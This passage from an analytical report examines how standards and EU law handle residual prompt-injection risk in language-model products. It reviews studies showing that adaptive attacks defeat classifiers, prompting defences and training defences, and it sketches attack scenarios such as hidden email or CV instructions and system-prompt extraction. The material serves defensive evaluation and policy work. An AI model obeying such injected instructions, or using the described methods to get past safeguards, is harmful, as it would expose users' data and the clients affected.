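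The standard sets no such number for software faults. It instead prescribes stricter development and testing methods at each level, on the reasoning that faulty code fails every time it receives the triggering input. An annex describes a statistical argument for existing software with a long record, but the argument holds only if the test inputs have the same distribution as the inputs in use. This condition is reasonable for a boiler, whose temperature doesn't depend on which values the code misreads, but not when an attacker is searching for inputs that make the code fail.

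By these definitions, the misses of the assistant's classifier are systematic. A hostile email that scores below the threshold *t* will normally score below it every time, on every copy of the product, until the supplier changes the classifier or the threshold. The system-prompt rule is a less clear case, because the model's output is partly random. But an attacker can raise the chance of success by rewording the email, which makes this randomness unlike wear in a relay.

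The distinction affects how much protection a second safeguard adds. If two relays each fail independently on 1% of demands, both fail on 1 demand in 10,000. If two classifiers each miss 1% of hostile emails, the share that gets past both could be anywhere from zero to 1%. It will probably be well above 1 in 10,000 if the suppliers trained both on similar emails, because an email that gets past one is more likely to get past the other.

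ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI in safety functions, sorts AI technology into three classes: technology that existing safety standards can cover, technology that they can cover only with additional methods, and technology for which nobody has identified adequate methods. ISO/IEC have since worked on turning this guidance into requirements in TS 22440. TR 5469 is about accidents, so even a classifier that met its conditions would need separate evidence of how it performs against attackers.

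### The precedents compared

| Precedent | Event counted | Unit | Assumed attacker | Test size | Confidence level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strength of function, Common Criteria 2.3 | Defeat of a mechanism by direct attack | Effort, including time | Low, moderate or high attack potential | No sample; evaluator checks the analysis | None |
| FIPS 140-2 guessing limits | Successful random login | Attempt and minute | Someone guessing at random | No sample; calculation | None |
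| FIDO false accept rate | Wrong person accepted | Verification transaction | Impostor who makes no effort | 25 or 245 subjects | 80% |
| FIDO spoofing limit | Fake accepted | Presentation of one type of fake | Someone with one of 14 types of fake | 15 subjects | Not stated with the limit |
| IEC 61508, random hardware failures | Dangerous failure | Demand or hour | None | Reliability data for the parts | At least 70% for failure data |

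The limits in the first two rows come from counting the possible guesses, so they needed no sample. Where testers had to measure failure rates, they attached a confidence level to the results for accidental errors, but they tested deliberate attacks with few subjects and accepted much higher failure rates. Of the safeguards in the table, a prompt-injection classifier is most like the one in the spoofing row.

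### What would work for the email assistant

The separate spoofing test for biometric systems is the most useful precedent. A classifier's result on a fixed collection of old attacks resembles a false accept rate, because the people behind those attacks weren't trying to beat this particular classifier. A standard could require a second figure from testers who are trying to beat it, and forbid suppliers to quote the first figure without the second. If biometrics are any guide, the second figure could be hundreds of times worse.

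The types of attack in the test would need regular revision. The FIDO Alliance took several years to add deepfakes to its tests. NIST's latest guidelines also cover attackers who bypass the camera and feed false images directly into the software, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*. The industry calls this an injection attack, which is unrelated to prompt injection. A certificate for a classifier should therefore list the types of attack the laboratory tried and the date of testing.

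The rule about thresholds could apply almost unchanged. A supplier would have to report missed attacks and false alarms at the same threshold *t*, and ship the product set to that threshold.

A stated confidence level is also worth having, though it is less informative for prompt injection than for fingerprint recognition. FIDO's laboratories recruit test subjects from a population of people whose fingers stay much the same, but there is no comparably stable population of prompt injections to sample from. A confidence interval can account for chance in drawing 1,000 emails from a larger collection, but not for attacks unlike those in the collection.

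Retry limits work if the supplier can identify who is trying. If an attack succeeds once in 50 tries and the product cuts the attacker off after three, the attacker's chance of success falls to about 6%. Such a limit is practical against a jailbreak, where the attacker usually has an account that the supplier can suspend. It is harder to enforce against prompt injection, because a stranger can send each email from a new address. The PIN terminal avoids this problem by locking for everyone after repeated failures, but an office can't stop accepting mail whenever somebody sends three suspicious messages.

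An attacker may also be able to test his guesses where the company can't see them. He has to enter PINs at the terminal he wants to open, where failures count against him, but he can try out emails on his own copy of the assistant and send only the one that works.

### One working prompt, many copies

The calculations for PINs also assume that the evaluator knows how many possibilities the attacker faces. This was partly a simplification even for PINs, because the average of 2,513 guesses treats every PIN as equally likely. The 2005 manual noted that patterns in people's choices affect the search, and suppliers were to advise users against dates of birth. An attacker who starts with popular PINs will usually need fewer guesses. Still, the attacker never needs more than 5,026, and there is no equivalent limit for the classifier.

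The more serious difference is what happens after an attack succeeds. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a terminal with its own randomly chosen PIN, and an attacker gets five guesses at each. He can expect to open about one terminal, and its PIN won't help him open the others.

Suppose the 1,000 companies use identical copies of the email assistant, and 1% of the attacks in a test collection get through. If each copy failed independently, an attacker who picked one email at random from the collection and sent it to every company would succeed at about ten of them. Because the copies are identical, the email instead has a 1% chance of working at every company and a 99% chance of working at none, leaving aside the model's random choice of words. The average is still ten companies, but the risk is now that all 1,000 are compromised at once.

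The attacker can also choose which email to send by testing on his own copy first. If he tries 100 unrelated emails, and each has a 1% chance of working, he has a 63% chance of finding at least one that does. He then sends that one to all 1,000 companies. The companies could learn very little about this attacker from the 1% missed-attack rate, even though it was accurate.

Real copies differ somewhat because companies write their own system prompts, connect different tools and may run different versions of the model. An email that works on the trial copy may therefore fail at many companies. A shared product also helps the defenders, because the supplier can correct the classifier for all its customers at once if it learns of the attack. The benefit depends largely on how quickly somebody notices the attack.

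Biometric spoofs fall between the two cases. A recipe for silicone fingers can spread widely, but the attacker still has to obtain each victim's fingerprint and make a new finger, whereas many prompt injections require no information about the victim beyond an address.

The 2005 manual already covers part of this. Once a weakness was public, evaluators scored the effort of looking it up instead of the effort of discovering it. But they still scored one product at a time, and none of the limits in the table reflects how many customers a single successful attack would affect. A standard for language-model products would have to require that number separately.

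## What do AI security standards and laws say about the risk that remains?

European standards bodies and legislators have begun to write rules for AI products, and in several of them they acknowledge that some risk will remain. In most cases the supplier has to warn its customers about that risk but doesn't have to quantify it, for example by disclosing what share of attacks succeed or how many customers one successful attack would reach.

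### "Withstand" attacks, although risk "will remain"

ETSI's baseline security standard for AI, EN 304 223, dates from December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standard. It is voluntary for companies unless a contract or a regulator requires it.

Two provisions of ETSI's standard are hard to reconcile. Provision 5.1.2-2 requires developers and system operators to ensure that AI systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". ETSI also asks them, in provision 5.1.3-4 on monitoring, to recognise that "a higher level of risk will remain" in AI systems despite controls. It doesn't say what the risk is higher than, but presumably it means the risk in ordinary software.

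"Withstand" is more workable if it means limiting the damage from an attack. If it meant stopping every attack, no supplier of an email assistant could comply, and the second provision would describe a permanent breach of the first. The last item in ETSI's list, "AI system failure", also suggests the more workable reading. A system can't prevent a failure that has already happened, so withstanding one must mean limiting the damage. The email assistant would then withstand a prompt injection if the model follows the instructions in the stranger's email but the permission check refuses to send the file. This fits another requirement, that an AI system have only the permissions on other systems that its function needs. But ETSI doesn't define "withstand". It also doesn't say how capable an attacker the system has to withstand, which a Common Criteria evaluator would need to know to reach a verdict.

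ETSI defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs, which covers prompt injection. However, ETSI names prompt injection only in the introduction, and the provision on threat modelling gives other examples: data poisoning, model inversion (inferring sensitive training data from a model's outputs) and membership inference (working out whether a particular record was in the training data).

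### What a developer must do, and what it may skip

ETSI writes requirements with "shall" and recommendations with "should". A company that ignores every "should" can still claim to conform. The difference matters a great deal for residual risk:

| Subject | Shall | Should |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing | Test every system before release as part of a security assessment | Use independent testers with relevant skills |
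| Test findings | – | Share them with the operator |
| Threats that the developer cannot resolve | Tell operators, who tell end-users | Describe the risks, possible impacts and recommended actions in detail |
| Documentation | Keep an audit trail of the design | Include guardrails, limitations and possible failure modes |
| Logs | Record system and user actions | Analyse the records for breaches and odd behaviour |
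| Major updates | – | Test them as if they were a new version |

The right-hand column contains most of what the head of IT would want to see. Her supplier must test the assistant but may use its own staff and keep the detailed results private.

The duty to pass on unresolved threats (5.1.3-2) is the closest ETSI comes to requiring a residual-risk statement. The supplier of the email assistant would have to tell the company about prompt injection, and the company would have to tell its staff. But ETSI only recommends the details, so one sentence would meet the requirement: "Emails may contain text that affects the assistant's behaviour." The head of IT could do little with this warning, and an employee could do even less because he can't see the white text hidden in the invoice he is asking about.

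ETSI doesn't require anyone to warn people other than those who supply, run or use the system. If the confidential file concerns a client, much of the harm falls on the client, whom nobody has to warn. The duty to warn also begins only when somebody identifies a threat, which gives suppliers a reason not to look for threats. ETSI weakens that incentive by requiring threat analysis and tests, but the supplier decides how thorough they are. Developers also need contingency plans for risks that they can't fix with an update, which is useful for a weakness like prompt injection.

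None of the provisions contains a metric. They don't specify how many attacks to try, whether testers should adapt their attacks to the product, or what result counts as a failure. ETSI refers to a companion document on conformance, TS 104 216, for guidance on evaluation. The companion was still in development when ETSI announced the standard in January 2026, according to a notice carried by Wired-Gov. ETSI lists it among the references that are helpful but not required for conformance, so two assessors could apply quite different tests and both certify against the same standard. A separate ETSI specification, TS 104 008, covers continuous conformity assessment for systems that change after release. Digital Watch's *New ETSI standard defines cybersecurity rules for AI systems* mentions a forthcoming report on generative AI, TR 104 159.

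ETSI recommends documenting guardrails, but its definition doesn't distinguish code from prompts. A supplier could therefore follow the recommendation by listing five guardrails, four of which are sentences in the system prompt. The head of IT would have to ask which of the five enforce a rule in code. ETSI could fix this fairly easily by having developers state which rule, if any, each guardrail enforces regardless of what the model outputs.

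### The NCSC's advice: perhaps don't use a language model

David C's post for the NCSC, also from December 2025, goes further than ETSI. Since no product will fully remove the risk of prompt injection, he concludes that a language model may be the wrong choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

He suggests judging what is tolerable by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. For the email assistant, the worst case is a stranger searching an employee's mailbox and sending messages in that employee's name. If the head of IT could not accept this, she should remove some of the tools or do without the assistant.

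He also passes on a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. After reading a stranger's email, the assistant could do only what a stranger can do, so it could still summarise the email but not search the mailbox or forward a file. This would be much safer, but many customers would probably find the product disappointing.

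With the worst-case test, nobody has to estimate how likely an attack is to succeed, but a supplier also gets no credit for a better safeguard. By this test alone, a classifier that stops 999 attacks in 1,000 is no better than one that stops 100. David C evidently doesn't apply the test this strictly, because he also recommends techniques that make attacks harder, such as marking the untrusted parts of the input. He warns buyers about suppliers that claim to "stop" prompt injection and prefers those who understand how their products reduce it.

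His post is non-binding advice. The UK government also has a voluntary Code of Practice on AI cyber security, which it planned to align with EN 304 223, according to Wired-Gov.

### Acceptable risk under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act's most detailed duties apply to "high-risk" systems. The CV-scoring tool from David C's example would be high-risk because the Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes employment, but an office email assistant normally would not be. Under the Act, the CV-scoring tool's supplier is its "provider" and the employer who uses it is a "deployer".

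These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, the National Law Review reported. A CV-scoring tool that reaches the market before 2 December 2027 is exempt until its provider significantly changes the design. But if the tool is intended for public authorities, the provider and the authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

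The European Commission's *Article 9* requires providers to take measures such that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable". The wording leaves open who judges. For a CV-scoring tool it will in practice be the provider, because biometric systems are the only Annex III use for which the Act currently provides for outside assessment bodies. Unlike the head of IT, who accepts risks for her own organisation, this provider decides for employers and job applicants, who bear most of the consequences.

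Article 9 requires the provider to first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible. The provider must then add controls, where appropriate, for the risks it can't eliminate, and inform deployers. This order favours deterministic controls. For instance, code could compare the text a recruiter sees on the page with the text the model receives, and reject any CV in which they differ. The provider could then add a classifier to detect visible text written to influence the score.

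Article 9 covers only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and only those that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through design or technical information. A provider would have a weak case for excluding prompt injection on the grounds that nobody can eliminate it, because the provider can reduce the risk and can certainly inform employers about it.

Article 9 mentions probability only in its requirements for testing. Providers have to test "against prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. Suppose a provider decides in advance that hidden instructions may raise a candidate's score in at most 2% of 500 test CVs. It finds nine such cases, or 1.8%, and passes. The provider can't change the threshold after seeing the results, but it chose both the threshold and the CVs, which might have come from a public collection that its own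 classifier was trained on. Article 9 doesn't require testing with attacks designed against the particular product.

The phrase "overall residual risk" could help with the problem of identical copies. A careful provider would consider how many employers one working line could affect, but Article 9 doesn't explicitly require this. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, which examines how the Act treats proportionality, also concludes that providers need further guidance.

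### What deployers learn about cybersecurity

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires a high-risk system to be "as resilient as possible" against errors and faults, but simply "resilient" against attempts by unauthorised third parties to exploit its vulnerabilities. The second duty is worded more strictly, but the next sentence softens it by requiring only that the technical solutions be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks.

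Article 15 covers inputs designed to make a model err, which include a CV with a hidden instruction, though it doesn't mention prompt injection by name. Jailbreaks fit less well, because the article refers to unauthorised third parties, and a recruiter who jailbreaks her employer's own tool is hard to describe as one. The provider would have to treat her jailbreak as foreseeable misuse under Article 9 instead.

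*Article 13* requires the instructions for use to give the level of accuracy, "including its metrics, robustness and cybersecurity", against which the provider has tested the system and which deployers can expect. The natural reading is that the provider must give metrics for accuracy but only a "level" for robustness and cybersecurity. A provider could write that its tool ranks candidates as a panel of recruiters would in 91% of cases and has "a high level of protection against manipulation". An employer could check the accuracy figure. The statement about manipulation might satisfy the wording, but the employer would learn nothing from it about how likely a hidden line is to work.

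Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy, robustness and "other relevant performance metrics", which may or may not include cybersecurity. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) analyses Article 15 and aims to help with this work by connecting the legal terms with machine-learning research.

Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. If the Commission accepts a standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, a system that follows it is presumed to comply. The candidate for cybersecurity is prEN 18282, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are preparing. It is still a draft, so following it gives no such presumption. Parliament and Council named late standards among their main reasons for postponing the duties. ETSI has a finished standard, EN 304 223, but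 it cites the AI Act only as background and doesn't state that conformance satisfies Article 15.

The 2026 amendment added one more disclosure, which could apply to the email assistant. If the company starts using the assistant to rank job applications, it turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one and becomes the provider of that system. The original supplier must then tell the company about "known limitations and failure modes" and give it technical access for testing. The supplier can avoid this duty by clearly specifying beforehand that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system, and many suppliers will probably do so in their terms.

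### A ban that depends on safeguards

The AI Act addresses probabilistic safeguards most explicitly in its ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies from 2 December 2026. It also covers general image generators if such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to "reliably prevent" it.

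In the recitals, the European Parliament and Council list safeguards that could count, including refusal training, prompt guardrails, content classifiers and filters. These measures are considered adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. The recital therefore accepts a lower probability, although the article requires reliable prevention. Courts use recitals to interpret articles but can't use them to override the text, so a provider whose filter fails once in 10,000 requests may not know which wording a court will follow.

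The ban also limits which attackers providers have to consider. Their safeguards have to account for foreseeable workarounds that don't involve "significant technical modification". The rule therefore covers a user who rewords a prompt, but probably not someone who downloads an open model and retrains it. This limit works somewhat like an attack potential in the Common Criteria, although legislators set no point scale and no number of attempts. Without a number of attempts, "reproducible" is also hard to apply, because almost any output is reproducible if a user can try often enough.

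A security standard could use this structure, which names the unwanted outcome, sets a rough limit on the attacker's effort and requires a demonstrable reduction. The standard would still need a way to measure the reduction.

### Does a weakness that nobody can fix breach the Cyber Resilience Act?

The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of hardware and software products, covers many products that the AI Act's high-risk rules don't. These probably include the email assistant if its supplier sells it as software, though a pure web service may fall outside the Act. Under the text adopted in 2024, its reporting duties apply from 11 September 2026 and its product requirements from 11 December 2027.

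Annex I of the Cyber Resilience Act, as reproduced at cyberresilienceact.eu, requires products to come to market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". Prompt injection is a vulnerability that suppliers of language-model products know about and cannot remove. A theorem by NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev suggests that no set of guardrails could be complete. Under a strict reading, the rule would keep all these products off the market.

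Under the Act, a vulnerability can be a "susceptibility" as well as a flaw, and "susceptibility" describes prompt injection rather well. Sorena's *Known exploitable vulnerabilities at launch* explains that a vulnerability is exploitable if an adversary could effectively use it under practical operating conditions. According to the same summary, draft guidance from the Commission treats a vulnerability as known once it appears in relevant public sources. NeuralTrust, an AI security company, considers the full term hard to apply to a weakness that is a matter of likelihood and can't be traced to one faulty piece of code.

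Two features of the rule support a milder reading. It applies only "where applicable" and on the basis of the supplier's own cybersecurity risk assessment. Exploitability also depends on operating conditions, so both the model and the rest of the product affect it.

Suppose a tester has an email that reliably makes the model draft a message containing a secret file. If the permission check refuses the outside recipient, an attacker can't use that email to have the file sent to them. Without the check, the assistant has a known exploitable vulnerability on any ordinary reading of the term, and a supplier that ships it anyway is probably in breach.

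A harder case is an assistant with no permission check and a classifier that has stopped every malicious email anyone has tried. The supplier knows that some email will get through but doesn't know which. This general susceptibility is probably not a breach on its own, because if it were, legislators would have banned nearly all language-model software without mentioning it, while regulating the same technology in detail in the AI Act. But that is an inference about what they meant, and it becomes less convincing the more damage the assistant can do after reading a stranger's email. No court can settle the point before the requirement applies.

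The Commission's guidance on repairs doesn't settle it either. According to the law firm Freshfields, a supplier deciding whether to fix a known exploitable vulnerability immediately should weigh the danger against any good reason for a short delay, such as fixing other problems in the same release. This assumes that a fix exists, so it works for an update that blocks one particular wording but not for the underlying weakness.

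A rule about "known" vulnerabilities can also give suppliers a reason not to look for them. The Act partly counters this by requiring regular security tests. Suppliers must also report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and to a national response team, with a first warning within 24 hours. They must tell users about known or foreseeable circumstances that may lead to significant cybersecurity risks. Prompt injection seems to be such a circumstance, but the supplier can describe it in words alone, without giving figures.

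The answer also affects compliance with the AI Act. Under the 2026 amendment, a high-risk system that meets the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act counts as complying with Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. If regulators interpret "known exploitable vulnerability" leniently, a provider could satisfy both laws without reporting a missed-attack rate to anyone outside the company.

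### NIST and OWASP

American guidance is voluntary for most companies. NIST is adapting its catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, to AI through "overlays", which each select and adjust controls for one type of use. Its August 2025 concept paper proposed five overlays, including one for generative AI assistants and two for agents. Many controls in the catalogue contain blanks that an organisation fills in, such as how many failed logins trigger a lockout. An overlay could include similar blanks for a classifier, covering the permitted missed-attack rate, the test collection and the number of attempts.

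NIST published a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile in December 2025. The profile applies the agency's Cybersecurity Framework, a list of desirable outcomes, to securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. Organisations can use these outcomes to set priorities, but the framework doesn't specify how often a safeguard may fail.

OWASP, a volunteer community for software security, ranks prompt injection first among the risks to language-model applications. Its AI Security Verification Standard lists requirements that a reviewer can check one by one, at three levels of strictness. This format suits deterministic controls such as the permission check, but marking a requirement as met doesn't show how many attacks a classifier misses.

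The disclosure duties compare as follows:

| Text | What the supplier or operator has to disclose | To whom | In numbers? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EN 304 223 | Threats that the developer cannot resolve | Operators, then end-users | No |
| EN 304 223 | Limitations and possible failure modes | End-users | No |
| AI Act, Article 9 | Test metrics and thresholds, as part of the technical documentation | Authorities and assessment bodies | Yes, but the provider chooses the thresholds |
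| AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 | Accuracy | Deployers | Yes |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 | Level of robustness and cybersecurity | Deployers | Not clearly required |
| AI Act, Article 25 | Known limitations and failure modes | A company that turns the system into a high-risk one | No |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Circumstances that may lead to significant cybersecurity risks | Users | No |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting | ENISA and a national response team | No |
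| NCSC, NIST and OWASP documents | Nothing, unless a contract or an authority makes them binding | – | – |

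## What happens when attackers adapt to a published defence?

Suppose the supplier of the email assistant does more than the law requires and tells the head of IT that only 1% of attacks get past its safeguards. The figure may be accurate but come from a test in which nobody tried to beat those particular safeguards. Researchers who adapted their attacks to a defence have often raised the success rate from near zero to above 90%.

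### Static and adaptive tests

In a static test, the tester chooses the attacks before seeing how the defence responds, usually from a public collection, then runs them and counts the successes. This takes little effort, and another tester can repeat it on a different product and compare the results. But the attacks in the collection worked against some earlier product, and the developer of the new product may have trained its classifier on them.

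In an adaptive test, the tester tailors the attack to a specific defence, revising it after each response until it succeeds or the attempts run out. The result is usually the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. Each scenario combines a user's request, such as summarising this morning's mail, with an attacker's aim, such as forwarding a file to a stranger.

Cryptographers have assumed since the nineteenth century that the attacker knows how a system works. Researchers who study attacks on image classifiers learned to assume this too, after variants of known attacks broke one published defence after another. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that researchers forgot this lesson when they turned to language models, and that most developers of defences went back to testing against fixed lists of attacks or weak, generic ones.

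### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, tested 12 defences in four families. Prompting defences add text to the model's input. Training defences teach the model to resist known attacks. Filters are separate classifiers that check the model's input or output. Secret-knowledge defences run a check whose details the attacker isn't supposed to know. For most of these defences, the developers had reported attack success rates near zero.

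The study considers attackers with three levels of access. Some can see the model's internals, some see its outputs and the probabilities behind them, and some see only its outputs. The researchers set no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all. They used several kinds of automated attack and also ran a contest with over 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes.

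Most of the prompt-injection tests used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks in which a model has tools such as email. The automated search could make up to 800 queries for each of 80 scenarios. The table shows the share of scenarios in which the attack succeeded and how many ordinary tasks the model completed with the defence switched on.

| Defence | Family | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
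| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Prompting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | Secret knowledge | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

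The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so the static test could not show whether any of these products protected that model better than no defence.

The training defences did no better. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 trained to resist injections, according to its developers. The adaptive search reached 96%. Automated attacks succeeded every time against StruQ, which also targets injections, and Circuit Breakers, which targets jailbreaks. They also bypassed Data Sentinel, a secret-knowledge defence, in every case.

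Keeping MELON's design secret from the attacker helped somewhat, but the defence still failed in most scenarios. With Llama 3.3 as the underlying model, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without any information about the defence, and in 95% when the researchers gave it full details of how MELON works.

### Rules in the system prompt

The two prompting defences in the table resemble the email assistant's system-prompt rule. Spotlighting is the marking technique that Abdelnabi and colleagues used in their email contest, while Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues found that fixed attacks succeeded against these defences as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.

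The 1% comes from using Spotlighting on top of MetaSecAlign. Adding Spotlighting did not lower the success rate under adaptive attack, which was 99% with it and 96% without it. The fixed attack succeeded against MetaSecAlign alone in 5% of scenarios, so a buyer who saw only the fixed-attack results might conclude that Spotlighting stops four attacks in five.

The researchers conclude that prompting defences make models no more robust. Their results for GPT-5 Mini support this slightly less well, since Spotlighting coincided with a fall in the attack success rate from 75% to 47%. They expect that a larger budget would produce a high success rate against that model too, but they didn't test this.

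A third prompting defence, RPO, uses an automatically optimised instruction to prevent jailbreaks. Automated attacks succeeded against it 96% to 98% of the time.

An attacker's persistence matters as well as their skill. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which an automated attacker, posing as a user, tried to extract three secrets from a system prompt with ten attacks per round. After 25 rounds, the prompt-based defences had leaked some material but none had collapsed, so a tester who stopped there would have reported a much better result than the final one. All of them collapsed in later rounds. Plain security rules such as "never reveal credentials" lasted until round 49, or about 490 attacks. The most durable version, with rules at both the start and the end of the prompt, collapsed in round 277.

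In the same experiment, an output filter written in ordinary code had a more impressive result, with no recorded leaks in 15,000 attacks, but the test could have missed some. The filter blocked replies that contained text from the system prompt, and the researchers counted a leak mainly when a reply contained a secret or a long passage word for word. A secret with spaces between its letters could have passed the filter without being counted. Several of the researchers also work for Swept AI, which sells tools for verifying such defences.

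One result in the experiment favours probabilistic safeguards. When the researchers combined all the defences except the output filter, only 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked anything, and none of those leaks included a secret. Each of these defences had failed badly on its own.

### Classifiers

Among the filters in the table, PIGuard resisted attacks best, but attackers still succeeded 71% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro. With PIGuard running, the model completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without it. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the filters would keep even this modest resistance if developers tuned them to a practical false-alarm rate. The head of IT would face the same trade-off when setting the threshold *t*. Attackers beat even the strictest filter in the study in most scenarios, and her staff would probably switch off a filter that strict.

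Many of the successful attacks looked like ordinary office text, with no obvious attempt to override the user. The researchers still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers, which seems right because much of the hostile mail an office receives is copied from elsewhere.

An earlier study had already found that classifiers can do very badly against an attacker who knows them. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, March 2025) tested eight defences for agents: three detectors, four changes to the model's input and one form of extra training. Every adaptive attack succeeded in more than half of 100 test cases. One detector, a fine-tuned classifier, caught 61% of the original attacks, but only 1% of the adaptive attacks on one agent and 10% of those on the other.

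Training looked like the strongest of the eight defences on the weaker agent, where it cut the success rate of the original attacks from 56% to 12%, but it too failed more than half the time under adaptive attack. On the other agent, the original attacks had succeeded only 9% of the time with no defence, so adaptive attacks succeeded far more often against the defended agent than the original attacks had against the undefended one.

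Zhan and colleagues gave their attackers full access to the agents and the defences, including the models' internals. An outsider attacking a commercial product has less access, so the study is better evidence about the detectors than about the danger to a particular office. It also used two small models that were already old, tested no combinations of defences and didn't measure how the defences affected normal use.

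### How much effort did the attacks take?

A Common Criteria evaluator would first ask how much effort an attack takes. Nasr and colleagues didn't set out to measure this, but their results give some indication. In the scenarios where the search succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the defence and model. Few of those attacks needed close to the full 800 queries.

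Suppose an expert (6 points) needs a week (1) to prepare such an attack on a trial copy of the email assistant, using public information and an afternoon's access to the real one (1). The attack scores 8, which is rated Basic, so the assistant fails at every level of vulnerability analysis. If the evaluator counts rented computing power as specialised equipment (4), the score rises to 12, and the assistant still fails from level 3 upwards. The week is a guess, but preparation would have to take several months to change these results much.

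Some of the conditions favoured the attacker. When the search attacked a filter, it received the filter's confidence score after each attempt. A stranger emailing the company would normally get no such feedback unless he had a copy of the product that displays the score. The researchers also tested most defences on their own. The main exception is MetaSecAlign, which they paired with each of the others. Even with PIGuard in front of it, the attack success rate was 64%.

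The figures can't be used to rank the 12 defences, because the researchers used each developer's own type of test where they could. The success rate for a jailbreak defence and that for an injection defence therefore count different events. The researchers also left out defences that commit the model to a plan before it reads untrusted text, because most of the chosen attacks could not have worked against them.

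The contest's results look very different depending on what one counts. Against MELON on Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 0.4% of submissions succeeded. Yet at least one person succeeded in every one of the 29 scenarios that the researchers used to compare people with automated search, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. The share of submissions that succeed also depends heavily on who enters. On the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, submissions succeeded more often with PromptGuard switched on (23.8%) than without it (9.3%). The filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers, so the difference probably reflects who entered.

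### What has changed since

Later studies have qualified these results more than they have contradicted them. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the closest to a replication, tested seven defences from the same four families on two small models. On one model, the average of each defence's worst result rose from 21.7% under static attacks to 41.8% under adaptive ones. On the other, it rose by 11.5 percentage points. These increases are much smaller than those in the original study, and they may be partly an artefact, because the static rates come from 420 cases and the adaptive rates from 40 that the researchers had picked as vulnerable.

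Attackers also need access to the right model. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) found that attacks developed on small open models did not carry over to GPT-5. An attacker that could query GPT-5 directly succeeded about 5% of the time, and in 30% of scenarios within four attempts. (The two figures probably count attempts differently, since four attempts at 5% can give at most 20%.) Attacking the email assistant is therefore harder for someone who can't get a trial copy or doesn't know which model the supplier uses.

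Some newer defences have done well in adaptive tests. In a study by He and colleagues, models were trained to check each action against the user's request, and each of six adaptive attacks succeeded in fewer than 10% of cases. This is encouraging, but the developers ran the test themselves on 40 cases, so a single success changes the rate by 2.5 percentage points. Results also vary with the type of document and the type of attack, which an average can hide. When the developers of *MINE* (2026), a method for removing suspicious passages, tested it against an attacker who knew the algorithm, the attacker's success rate was 4.76% on one collection of documents and 23.20% on another. In *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), a guard for agents cut the success rate of adapted attacks on private data from 43.3% to 8.3%, but only from 53.3% to 43.3% for another type of attack.

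The large developers now train their models against attackers that adapt during training. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.6 with an automated attacker that had reliably broken its models up to GPT-5.5. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports high robustness for the new model but states that "robustness remains far from solved".

Google DeepMind's newest results support that caution. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, note that fixed attacks had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. A supplier that builds on one of these models can therefore report a static success rate near zero without adding any safeguard of its own. The researchers then ran adaptive attacks on 100 scenarios, using different models as the attacker. The most robust model they tested, Gemini 4 Argon, gave these results:

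| Attacking model | Attempts allowed per scenario | Scenarios in which an attack succeeded |
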